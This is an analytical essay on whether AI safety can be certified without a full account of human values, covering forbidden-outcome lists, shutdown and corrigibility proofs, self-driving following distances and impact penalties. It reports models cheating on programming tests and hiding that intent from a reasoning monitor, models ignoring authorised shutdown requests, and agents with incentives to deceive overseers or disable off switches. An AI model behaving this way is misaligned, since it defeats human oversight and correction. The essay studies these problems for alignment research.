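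The thesis is plausible, but it concerns what an AI would need to do good without further guidance. The lift's safety property can be stated in one line without describing its passengers' values, which would take many pages. A comment below the article accepts that much of the difficulty would disappear for an AI that only carries out assigned tasks, if people had a simple and robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones. The commenter doubts that they do, since even the instruction "paint all the cars pink" has to rule out filling the galaxies with pink cars. The two sides can therefore agree that human values are complex but disagree about whether a definition of catastrophe must be complex too.

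### Variables left out of the objective

The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave a more mathematical reason for concern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less for the rest. If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resources on one the objective includes, and score higher.

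Their example is a content feed. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers' objective includes only the first two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with high diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Designers' objective | Total value |
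|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Designers who checked on the feed midway would be pleased with it, but by the end it is worse than when they started. If the omitted attributes can fall much further, and gains elsewhere can't make up for unlimited losses, the total value can drop below any level.

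In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that fixed objectives will become increasingly untenable because they are difficult to specify completely and correctly. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

### The argument in steps

Together, these points give an argument against certifying advanced AI with anything less than a full account of human values:

1. A capable system searches many plans and carries out the one that scores best on its task.
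2. Any list of forbidden outcomes that people write leaves out some harmful ones.
3. When an omitted harm helps with the task, plans that include it score higher, so the search favours them.
4. Therefore, a capable enough system will do harm while obeying the list.
5. Only a specification that contains everything people care about leaves nothing out.
6. Therefore, only such a specification is safe.

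Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates steps 2 and 3 with an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They eventually forbid the AI and any other machine to drug people by force, so it plans to pay humans to do it. Each new plan closely resembles the last because whatever made the last one score well still makes similar plans score well. Companies often respond similarly to a new law, by finding the nearest practice that is still legal. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example from AI, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which repeatedly found a strategy close to the blocked one when the rules of a naval wargame changed.

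Arbital also explains that a ban can work when every alternative can be checked. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square is equivalent to the centre. Step 2 applies to domains too rich for such a check.

### Ten plans out of 10,000

Suppose a system has 10,000 possible plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a rule blocks 990 of the harmful ones. Of the 9,010 permitted plans, ten are harmful. A system that picks a permitted plan at random does harm with probability 10/9,010, or about 0.1%, compared with 10% without the rule. But if those ten harmful plans score highest, an optimizer does harm every time, with or without the rule.

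Most systems would fall in between. One that looks at 100 of the permitted plans and takes the best has an 11% chance of finding a harmful one. For one that looks at 1,000, the chance is 69%. A rule that passes every test on a weak system can therefore fail on a stronger one.

A second rule may help less than expected, because the same people probably wrote both rules and may have overlooked the same ten harmful plans each time. If the second rule also blocks 99% of harmful plans, and its gaps are unrelated to those of the first, the two rules together leave 0.1 harmful plans on average.

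These figures depend heavily on step 3. If harm were unrelated to the score, the best permitted plan would be harmful only 0.1% of the time, no matter how hard the system searched. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a reason to expect harm and score to be related when a task can always use more resources, because harming people can free some up, but a program that translates recipes would have little to gain from it.

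### What search can and cannot break

If a property is true of every plan, an AI cannot find a plan that violates it, however long it searches. An AI could try billions of driving styles without finding one that takes a train past the point it is authorized to reach, as long as the brakes perform as the proof assumes.

A railway example also shows how a proved property differs from a nearly correct objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches at a junction:

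| Switches | People's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, an agent's error about a single state can be enough for the worst outcome, because the agent chooses that state. This holds however many states there are, and a system of 20 on/off switches has over a million. Their theorem shows that such an error can exist, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

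Adding the property "the trains never both turn" makes the agent's score for the crash irrelevant, and the agent sends both trains straight on. If its other scores were also wrong, the trains would be late but would not crash. At a larger junction, the engineers could forbid two trains on the same stretch of track without judging a million configurations one by one. Step 2 is weaker than it looks because one short property can exclude a huge number of outcomes that nobody has listed.

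The objection still applies to harms that the property doesn't cover and to errors in the model, which optimization can cause. Suppose an AI that tries to keep trains punctual always brakes as late and as hard as the proof allows. This wears the brakes until they can slow the train at only 0.7 m/s² instead of the 0.8 m/s² that the proof assumes. A train travelling at 40 m/s that starts braking with 1,060 m left then passes the end of its authority at nearly 11 m/s. A driver who braked early would have worn the brakes less and had more room to stop.

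### Restricting actions, tasks and search

Step 5 omits a simpler way to leave nothing out, which is to permit very little. In the example with 10,000 plans, people could examine 500 individually and allow only those they find harmless. If they judge correctly, this blocks every harmful plan without a general definition of harm, but it also blocks the other 8,500 harmless plans. Arbital similarly recommends that AI systems choose among approved kinds of strategy, and Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences works the same way. This approach suits a machine with few kinds of action, such as a railway signal. It works much less well for an AI that writes emails, because the effects of sending an email depend on its content and who reads it.

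Designers can also limit the task. Yudkowsky's wish rewarded every extra metre between the mother and the building, with no upper limit, so an explosion scored higher than a rescue. With a limited task, many plans can get the maximum score. If 5,000 of the 9,010 permitted plans get it, including the ten harmful ones, a system that chooses at random among those 5,000 does harm 0.2% of the time.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* supports part of this reply. It describes Russell's claim as likely to be true when a system maximises some of the variables, but less obvious when they only have to reach plausible values. However, it also describes how a system tasked with making exactly 100 widgets may try to make success as certain as possible. Such a system prefers a 99.99% chance to a 99.9% chance, and could improve its odds by taking control of anything that might interrupt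 production. Its designers would therefore also have to limit the certainty it aims for. Strict limits on time and resources would help, but would also make the system less useful for long projects.

The remaining option is to search less hard. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans. If it uses the top 10% of the permitted plans in the example, it has a 10/901 chance of doing harm, or 1.1%. With the top 1%, the chance rises to 11%. Cross and colleagues favour designs like this, which limit optimization pressure instead of relying only on training. However, a developer who gets worse plans from a quantilizer has a reason to switch back to an optimizer.

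In a comment on Arbital's article, alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether anyone would build the kind of system it describes. He thought maximising a goal while using improvised penalties to rule out some bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and expected reasonable developers to choose other designs. The reply was that his preferred alternative would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details.

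### How far current agents fit the picture

Language models only partly fit this description. They learn much of their behaviour from human writing, and developers don't give them a written score for every state of the world. If someone asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it will tell them to call the fire brigade. This is evidence that a capable system doesn't have to treat every request as a search through all physically possible plans, though Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it still applies.

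Later training brings these models closer to what the argument describes. Many developers train them on people's rankings of answers, which Cross and colleagues call a partial encoding of human values. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for passing tests on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests had run. A second model could often detect this by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, a moderate amount of training improved the model's behaviour. With more training, it continued to cheat but no longer wrote down that it intended to. This is close to what the argument predicts, including that the rule worked until the optimization became too strong.

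The 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the AI-assisted discovery of a flaw in Lean show how much searching AI systems can now do. An AI that can find a gap in a proof checker could probably find gaps in a list of forbidden outcomes. But people set the task in both cases, so these results don't show that the systems tend to search for such gaps on their own. Step 1 currently applies best to agents that developers train hard on an automatic score, as in the programming experiment, and much less well to ordinary conversation.

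### Shimi and Holtman on separate safety properties

Two researchers with experience in formal methods argued about what people would have to specify. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021), Adam Shimi wrote that the usual strategies of science and engineering don't transfer easily to AI alignment, because the systems don't exist yet. Koen Holtman replied that engineers use mathematics to design bridges before building them, and that researchers could use formal methods to design AI agents with provable safety properties.

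Shimi considered formal methods far too slow and weak for this. Researchers had needed two years to verify CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. He also thought that specifying alignment would be "on par with proving P != NP", a famous open problem about whether some answers that are quick to check are slow to find. Holtman answered that researchers should take small steps and specify separate, useful safety properties. He wrote that trying to specify all current and future human goals at once would be "pretty useless". Shimi replied that useful safety properties are also incredibly hard to specify for advanced systems, and asked for counterexamples.

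Comparing a full account of human values to P versus NP is fair, and may even be too optimistic. Mathematicians can state P versus NP exactly, and a proof checker could confirm a solution, but nobody has a test for whether a description of human values is correct. The comparison is a poor objection to Holtman, because he wasn't proposing such a description. AI has since made proofs faster, which weakens Shimi's complaint about speed but not his doubt about useful properties.

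Holtman responded with a list of about a dozen pieces of work. Much of this work, including his own *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), concerns whether an agent will let people stop it or change its goals. In that paper, he accepts much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. He thinks moral or legal constraints written into an agent's objective will probably have loopholes, and warns that people might not survive the discovery of one. He wants agents that don't resist when people try to close those loopholes, and engineers can state that property without first defining every kind of harm.

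## Certifying that people can still stop and change the system

If nobody can list every harm in advance, engineers might instead guarantee that people can correct the list later. Engineers who forgot the freight train can still add its speed limit, but only if the controller lets them stop the trains and change the program. An account of human values may have to be very long, but a system that people can correct doesn't need a complete one at the start. The technical literature calls such a system "corrigible". Engineers hope to certify this one property and let people deal with whatever else the specification left out.

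Ordinary programs are correctable because they can't think of ways to avoid correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that the difficulty starts when an agent can consider disabling its off switch, deceiving its programmers or building helpers without an off switch. An agent has a reason to do these things because, for almost any goal, it achieves more if it keeps running.

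### Why a reward for shutting down fails

Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a score Uₙ, a first attempt at stating their goals that may contain mistakes. They want to turn it into a score that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
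- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

The obvious design pays the agent Uₙ if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that the task is worth 10 and that people will press the button with probability 50%. At a cost of 1 to the task, the agent can deceive them into pressing less often or provoke them into pressing more often:

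| Agent's choice | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 50% | 5 + 0.5c |
| Deceive them | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke them | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent gains from deceiving people if c is below 7.75 and from provoking them if c is above 10.25. It might provoke them by doing harm on purpose so that they shut it down. If the penalty for manipulation is only 0.1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025 to prevent both, and the right value changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

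Soares and colleagues expect penalties for deception to fail in the same way as the drug bans in Arbital's example. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for gaps in the penalties.

They also examine utility indifference, a method developed by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which keeps adjusting the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the incentives in the table, but the agent then plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for construction machines, it won't accept any inconvenience to make them respond to the button.

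The agent may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment then gives the agent 10 after a press too, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues found no score that met all five requirements.

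### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Russell proposes making machines uncertain about their objective, which gives an agent its own reason to keep its off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the main model of this idea, the off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who always judges plans correctly is worth 6 on average, because the person would stop the plan if it were bad.

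However, if the person misjudges more than 40% of plans, waiting is worth less than 2 and the agent does better to disable the switch. An agent that is too sure of its goal also gains nothing from the switch. *The Veto Variable* adds that an agent with another source of the same information may disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide.

Soares and colleagues also objected that uncertainty about the goal doesn't help if the agent is designed to resolve it in the wrong way. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that requires. The agent is uncertain, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

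### The cost of agreeing on many values

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented two papers at the AI conference AAAI 2026 that argue for a small target. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi models alignment as a conversation between people and AI systems, using these symbols:

- M is the number of objectives. Each gives every state of the world a score from 0 to 1.
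- N is the number of participants, counting both people and AI systems.
- ε is the largest acceptable gap between two participants' expected scores.
- δ is the acceptable chance that a gap is larger than ε.
- D is the number of possible states of the world.

The participants start with different beliefs, send each other messages and update. They succeed when every pair agrees on every objective to within ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Even if they are perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power, Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange on the order of

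M N² log(1/ε) bits

"On the order of" leaves out a constant factor. Taking it as one, with ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, the minimum is:

| | N = 2 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 5 | 133 bits | 332,000 bits |
| M = 1,000,000 | 26.6 million bits | 66 billion bits |

A small M requires fewer bits, but 26.6 million bits is only about 3.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph, so even a million values would be feasible by this count. Nayebi calls encoding "all human values" inherently intractable, which follows from the formula only if the number of objectives becomes enormous. With 100 independent yes-or-no facts about the world and a separate objective for each combination, two participants would need over 10³¹ bits. Nobody has shown that human values are divided this finely, and people's judgement of one situation usually carries over to similar ones.

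Nayebi gets a higher minimum for a class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually:

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

Here ν, which is at most 1, measures how far apart the participants' beliefs are at the start. For a system of 20 on/off switches and ν = 0.5, two participants need about 2.1 million bits to agree on a single objective. Reducing M doesn't remove this requirement. If participants learn by sampling and their beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million accident, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the difference. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on few values and concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations.

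### Five utilities in strict order

Nayebi's other paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes correctability as the small target. An assistant has an action in mind. It can take the action at once and bypass the off switch, wait for a person to approve it or turn the assistant off, or turn itself off. Five utilities score the result:

- Deference (U₁) is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts at once or turns itself off.
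- Switch access (U₂) is 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would be had the assistant done nothing. It falls towards −1 as that likelihood changes.
- Truthfulness (U₃) is +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Reversibility (U₄) compares a chosen set of measures, such as whether people can still reach the switch, with what they would have been had the assistant done nothing. It is 0 if they are the same and falls towards −1 as the average difference grows.
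- Task usefulness (U₅) lies between −B and B.

The order is strict, so a lower utility matters only when the higher ones are tied. Suppose B is 10, and the assistant can either wait or disable the switch and get more done. Truthfulness and reversibility are left out here to keep the sums short:

| | U₁ | U₂ | U₅ | Weights 2, 2, 1 | Weights 400, 200, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | +1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 402 |
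| Disable the switch and act | −1 | −1 | 9 | 5 | −591 |

A strict order picks waiting as soon as it compares U₁. The sum with small weights picks disabling the switch, because seven extra points on the task outweigh the rest. The sum with large weights agrees with the strict order, and this is how Nayebi implements it. The weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

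α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest penalty that U₄ can give. If c is 0.5, the weights 400, 200, 150, 100 and 1 meet all three conditions.

The best policy always waits, because any policy that sometimes doesn't can be improved by making it wait in those cases. Deference then rises by 2, which adds 800 to the total. At worst, truthfulness falls by 2, reversibility by 1 and the task score by 20, which subtracts 300 + 100 + 20 = 420. The total therefore rises by at least 380. This argument depends on the limit B, because if disabling the switch could add 2,000 to the task score, disabling it would score higher despite the large weights.

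This assistant waits for a person's decision even if that person often misjudges plans, whereas the agent in the off-switch game might not. But waiting is useless if the person approves everything. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and a careless overseer always approves, so the outcome is bad even though the assistant is perfectly correctable. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer turns the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

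### Learning errors and longer tasks

A real assistant would have to learn these utilities and would make mistakes. Let e be the largest error in its learned total score in any situation, and p the amount by which its policy falls short of the best. Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is at most

(p + 4e)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Each Δ is a safety margin like the 380 above. With these weights, the margins for lying and irreversible steps are 180 and 30. If p and e are both 0.1, the probability is at most 2.1%. If the learned score is off by 10 in even one situation, the limit on that probability exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Nayebi's abstract describes e as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst error, which is much harder to establish for a neural network.

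Nayebi extends the result to T rounds and requires any agent the assistant creates to inherit the same five utilities. A discount factor γ sets how much the assistant values the next round compared with the current one. The proof needs γ to be small enough that the gain from behaving well now exceeds the largest possible loss in all later rounds. The longer version, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), puts the limit on γ at 1/3 in the best case, and designers have to cap the rewards if γ is higher. But raising α₄ also forces the three weights above it to rise, and the limit is about 1/11 when all the conditions have to hold together.

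The limit on the failure probability also grows by a factor of

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

which is 168,421 for five rounds with γ = 0.05. The guarantee therefore gets worse only in proportion to the errors, but exponentially with the number of rounds.

Nayebi also bounds the risk of gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits none of the failures above, the chance that this measure ever passes λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the bound is 99.6%, so it provides little assurance.

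### What a checker can and cannot decide

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi asks whether a checker could tell if an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. No checker can do this for every agent. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs the program and disables its own off switch if the program finishes. A checker that was right about all such agents would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Omohundro's reply about programs in general also applies here, because engineers can still design an agent so that it can be verified.

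Nayebi's positive result holds for a limited number of steps. A checker can simulate the agent many times over those steps and report only "safe" or "unsafe", which keeps the developer's model and users' data private. Nayebi calls these short periods a "decidable island" and suggests checking the agent repeatedly.

Nayebi's 2025 proof defines "safe" as a zero probability of violation, but its test returns "safe" whenever violations appear to occur in under a quarter of runs. An agent that disables its off switch in one run out of ten would almost certainly pass. A stricter cut-off would help, but ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. Such testing is useful, but it provides much less assurance than the proof for the train.

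### Two objections from readers

One reader objected that nobody has a good theory of how to make strict priorities work. An agent whose first priority is keeping its off switch working will prefer a 99.9999% chance of doing so to a 99.9998% chance, no matter how much it must sacrifice its other priorities. It will act on its second priority only if it is certain that nothing it does can affect the first, which seems to require a very short planning horizon. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" and wastes resources repeatedly verifying that it can shut down.

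Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities measure only the current step, and that only the task utility depends on what happens much later. An assistant that waits therefore gets the full score for deference whatever happens later. The reader accepted this but thought the hard part would be building a real AI that considers only the current step for those four utilities but plans far ahead for its task.

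The reply is convincing for deference, because the assistant controls whether it waits. But switch access and reversibility depend on predictions about the world, where small differences will be common. Nayebi suggests ignoring effects on reversibility below a threshold. This would keep trivial effects from influencing the assistant's choices, but someone has to set the threshold. The theorem for many rounds still adds up all five utilities over time, which is why it requires such a small γ.

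Another reader wanted "don't kill all the humans" in the core, since people have to be alive to correct the system. Nayebi answered that it could be one of the measures in U₄. The reader thought fourth was a rather low priority for it. Nayebi said that it could go in U₂ instead, but that killing everyone would also remove many other options that U₄ protects, so the assistant would never do it for the sake of the task.

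This works only if the weights are chosen to account for how U₄ averages its measures. If there are 100 measures and an action ruins one, the penalty is 0.01. With the weights above, that subtracts 1 point, while the task can contribute up to 20. The condition on α₄ covers this case, but it requires a weight above 2,000 rather than the 100 used above.

### Human values inside the definitions

The five utilities differ widely in how much they encode human values. Switch access resembles the lift's door property, since engineers can define a working switch without asking what anyone wants from the machine. But shutdown itself can be hard to define. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while shutting everything down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

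Deference looks simple in Nayebi's game because the assistant either waits or doesn't. Outside the game, an assistant also affects which instructions people give. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a correctable agent as one that follows a person's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". People disagree about whether a doctor who frightens a patient with accurate statistics has influenced the patient inappropriately. Nayebi's truthfulness utility forbids false statements, and he relies on U₄ to block true but misleading ones that lead to irreversible outcomes.

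Almost every action changes something permanently, and the measures in U₄ determine which changes count as irreversible. If they cover only the off switch and the power supply, an assistant can propose draining a wetland without penalty. Nayebi points out that his proofs don't depend on specific measures, but this also means they can't show whether the chosen measures are good.

Supporters can answer that people will notice a missing measure and add it. Correctability's great advantage is that people can fix such omissions, and this works well when the resulting harm can be undone, but adding the measure later doesn't restore the wetland. People most need to specify in advance the harms they can't repair afterwards, and choosing those takes much the same judgement as writing a hazard list.

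### What people have tried on language models

There seems to be no published case of training a large model with these five ranked utilities, and Nayebi writes that his results are not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs". Others have tested related designs on a smaller scale. Holtman proved that a safety layer keeps an agent correctable in a large set of "non-hostile universes", and simulated it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a different construction and tests it by prompting language models to follow it. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on a programming task. With the new goal, they stopped trying to avoid the shutdown, but all the models still cheated about 90% of the time.

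Developers also train models to follow instructions generally, and this training already makes them stop in most cases when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave seven current models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three settings. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%. Some models verified a request and carried on anyway, often to finish the task.

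The results were much worse without the check. In one setting, Anthropic's Fable 5 went from complying every time to ignoring 23% of requests. Obedient models, however, also stopped for fake requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake shutdown request in files the models read while working, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 stopped in one. A definition of deference therefore has to specify whose requests count. Engineers can handle this with digital signatures, without a theory of human values.

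Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the evidence so far supports fears of catastrophe. In the most comprehensive earlier experiment he examined, three of thirteen models usually resisted shutdown, but nothing serious was at stake, and clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance. He also argues that the proposed solutions make systems perform much worse. Nayebi's assistant would have this problem because it waits for approval before every action. A programming agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need 1,000 approvals, and an overseer giving that many will find it hard to stay vigilant.

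## Can harm be written down without writing down what people want?

Correctability lets people postpone many decisions about harm, but they still have to specify in advance the harms they can't repair, such as a drained wetland. The six views differ on whether people can specify those harms without also writing down most of what they want.

People debating whether formal verification is a useful career for reducing AI risk have distinguished three cases:

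- **Formally specifiable safety:** someone can define safety in a form that a computer can check.
- **Informally specifiable safety:** someone can define it in mathematics or philosophy, but not in a form that a computer can use.
- **Nonspecifiable safety:** nobody will ever write an adequate definition.

Proofs help only in the first case, and according to a summary of the debate, nobody seemed to expect that case for advanced AI. But these cases concern safety as a whole, and it may be possible to formalise some harms and not others. Attempts to formalise specific harms give better evidence than debate about the general question.

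### A following distance for cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that Manheim's self-driving car must follow.

No car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, so "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its interpretation of this duty has five rules. A car must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must drive cautiously where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

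For the first rule, they calculate a minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

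Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

1. While responding, the rear car covers up to 30 + 1 = 31 m and reaches 32 m/s.
2. It then needs 32²/8 = 128 m to stop.
3. The front car stops within 30²/16 = 56.25 m.
4. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m.

This gap is large enough at every moment, not just when both cars have stopped. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

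If the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the front car, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof in KeYmaera X that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

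Like the one for trains, this formula leaves out what an earlier arrival is worth to the passengers.

### How hard will the car in front brake?

Engineers can measure how quickly their own car responds and how well it brakes, but they have to choose B for cars they know nothing about. With B = 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 84 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h) in the worst case.

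A larger B protects against more drivers but leaves less room for traffic. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap at 30 m/s, one lane can carry this many cars:

| Hardest braking assumed | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | 1,210 |
| 8 m/s² | 102.75 m | 1,000 |
| No limit | 159 m | 660 |

Yudkowsky has argued that a program should never hurt anyone, whatever the true value of a parameter its designers had to guess. For B, this would mean the bottom row, where a car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that incompatible with normal traffic and want regulators to choose reasonable values. Choosing B therefore means judging how much risk to accept in return for more traffic. Other parts of RSS need judgements too. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive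 driving as a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also propose a limit on overall risk. They assume that society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who cause about one death per million hours of driving in the United States. That would mean one death per billion hours, a figure inspired by air bags and aviation standards.

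This limit could lead to more deaths, even though it sounds cautious. Suppose a car causes one death per hundred million hours. Over a billion hours it would kill about 10 people, while human drivers would kill about 1,000. If a regulator bans this car for failing to meet the limit, people will drive themselves instead, and about 990 more people will die over those billion hours.

A sensible limit therefore depends on what people would do otherwise, as well as on how much they dislike the harm. Still, the limit is a single number, and a commuter and a pedestrian can bargain over it without agreeing on much else. Bargaining gets harder when there are several harms. For example, if longer gaps cause congestion that delays ambulances, people have to set limits for crashes and late ambulances together, which is closer to ranking outcomes.

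### Penalties for changing the world

RSS deals with a harm that everyone can name. An AI with many kinds of task could cause harms that nobody has listed, so some researchers have tried to define side effects in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the score

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. One way to calculate R is to choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then estimates how much the probabilities of these facts depend on whether anyone switched it on. Taking over the world would disturb many of them, so the designers wouldn't have to define a takeover.

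Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the states of the world that an agent can no longer bring about:

d = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum covers all n possible states x. The actual state is s, and the baseline s′ is a state chosen for comparison. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. The agent loses β × d from its reward.

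Suppose a delivery robot works in a room with a mug, a lamp and a ventilator. It can break each of them but can't repair anything. There are eight combinations of broken and intact objects, and the robot can reach all of them while everything is intact. If it breaks the mug, it can no longer reach the four combinations with an intact mug, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three objects, only one combination remains and d = 7/8. With β = 4, the penalty for breaking the mug is 2 points, so the robot won't break it to take a shortcut worth 1 point.

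However, the robot also loses 2 points for breaking the ventilator. In a room with more objects, the penalty for each breakage is half the previous one, so a robot that has already broken ten objects has little reason to avoid breaking an eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others. This could protect the ventilator, but it would bring human values into the definition.

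Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe the same problem at a chemical plant in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Suppose two reactions give the same output, but one also produces 2 kg of poison and the other 10 kg of oxygen. A penalty on the mass of waste favours the reaction that produces poison. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the AI would close the plant before switching to the reaction that produces oxygen. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to specify the value of side effects.

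A penalty also differs from a safety property because the agent can still take a penalized action if it gains enough by doing so. The robot will break the ventilator for any shortcut worth more than 2 points. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to have a maximum that the AI can easily come close to. Designers could instead forbid any plan with d above some limit. This would turn the measure into a safety property, but it would still treat the mug and the ventilator alike.

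### Choosing what to compare with

Each of the usual baselines can lead to bad behaviour:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent prevents changes that people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work. It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break. |
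| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores harm that inaction would also cause. If a car would crash without steering, its agent loses nothing for spilling coffee in it. |
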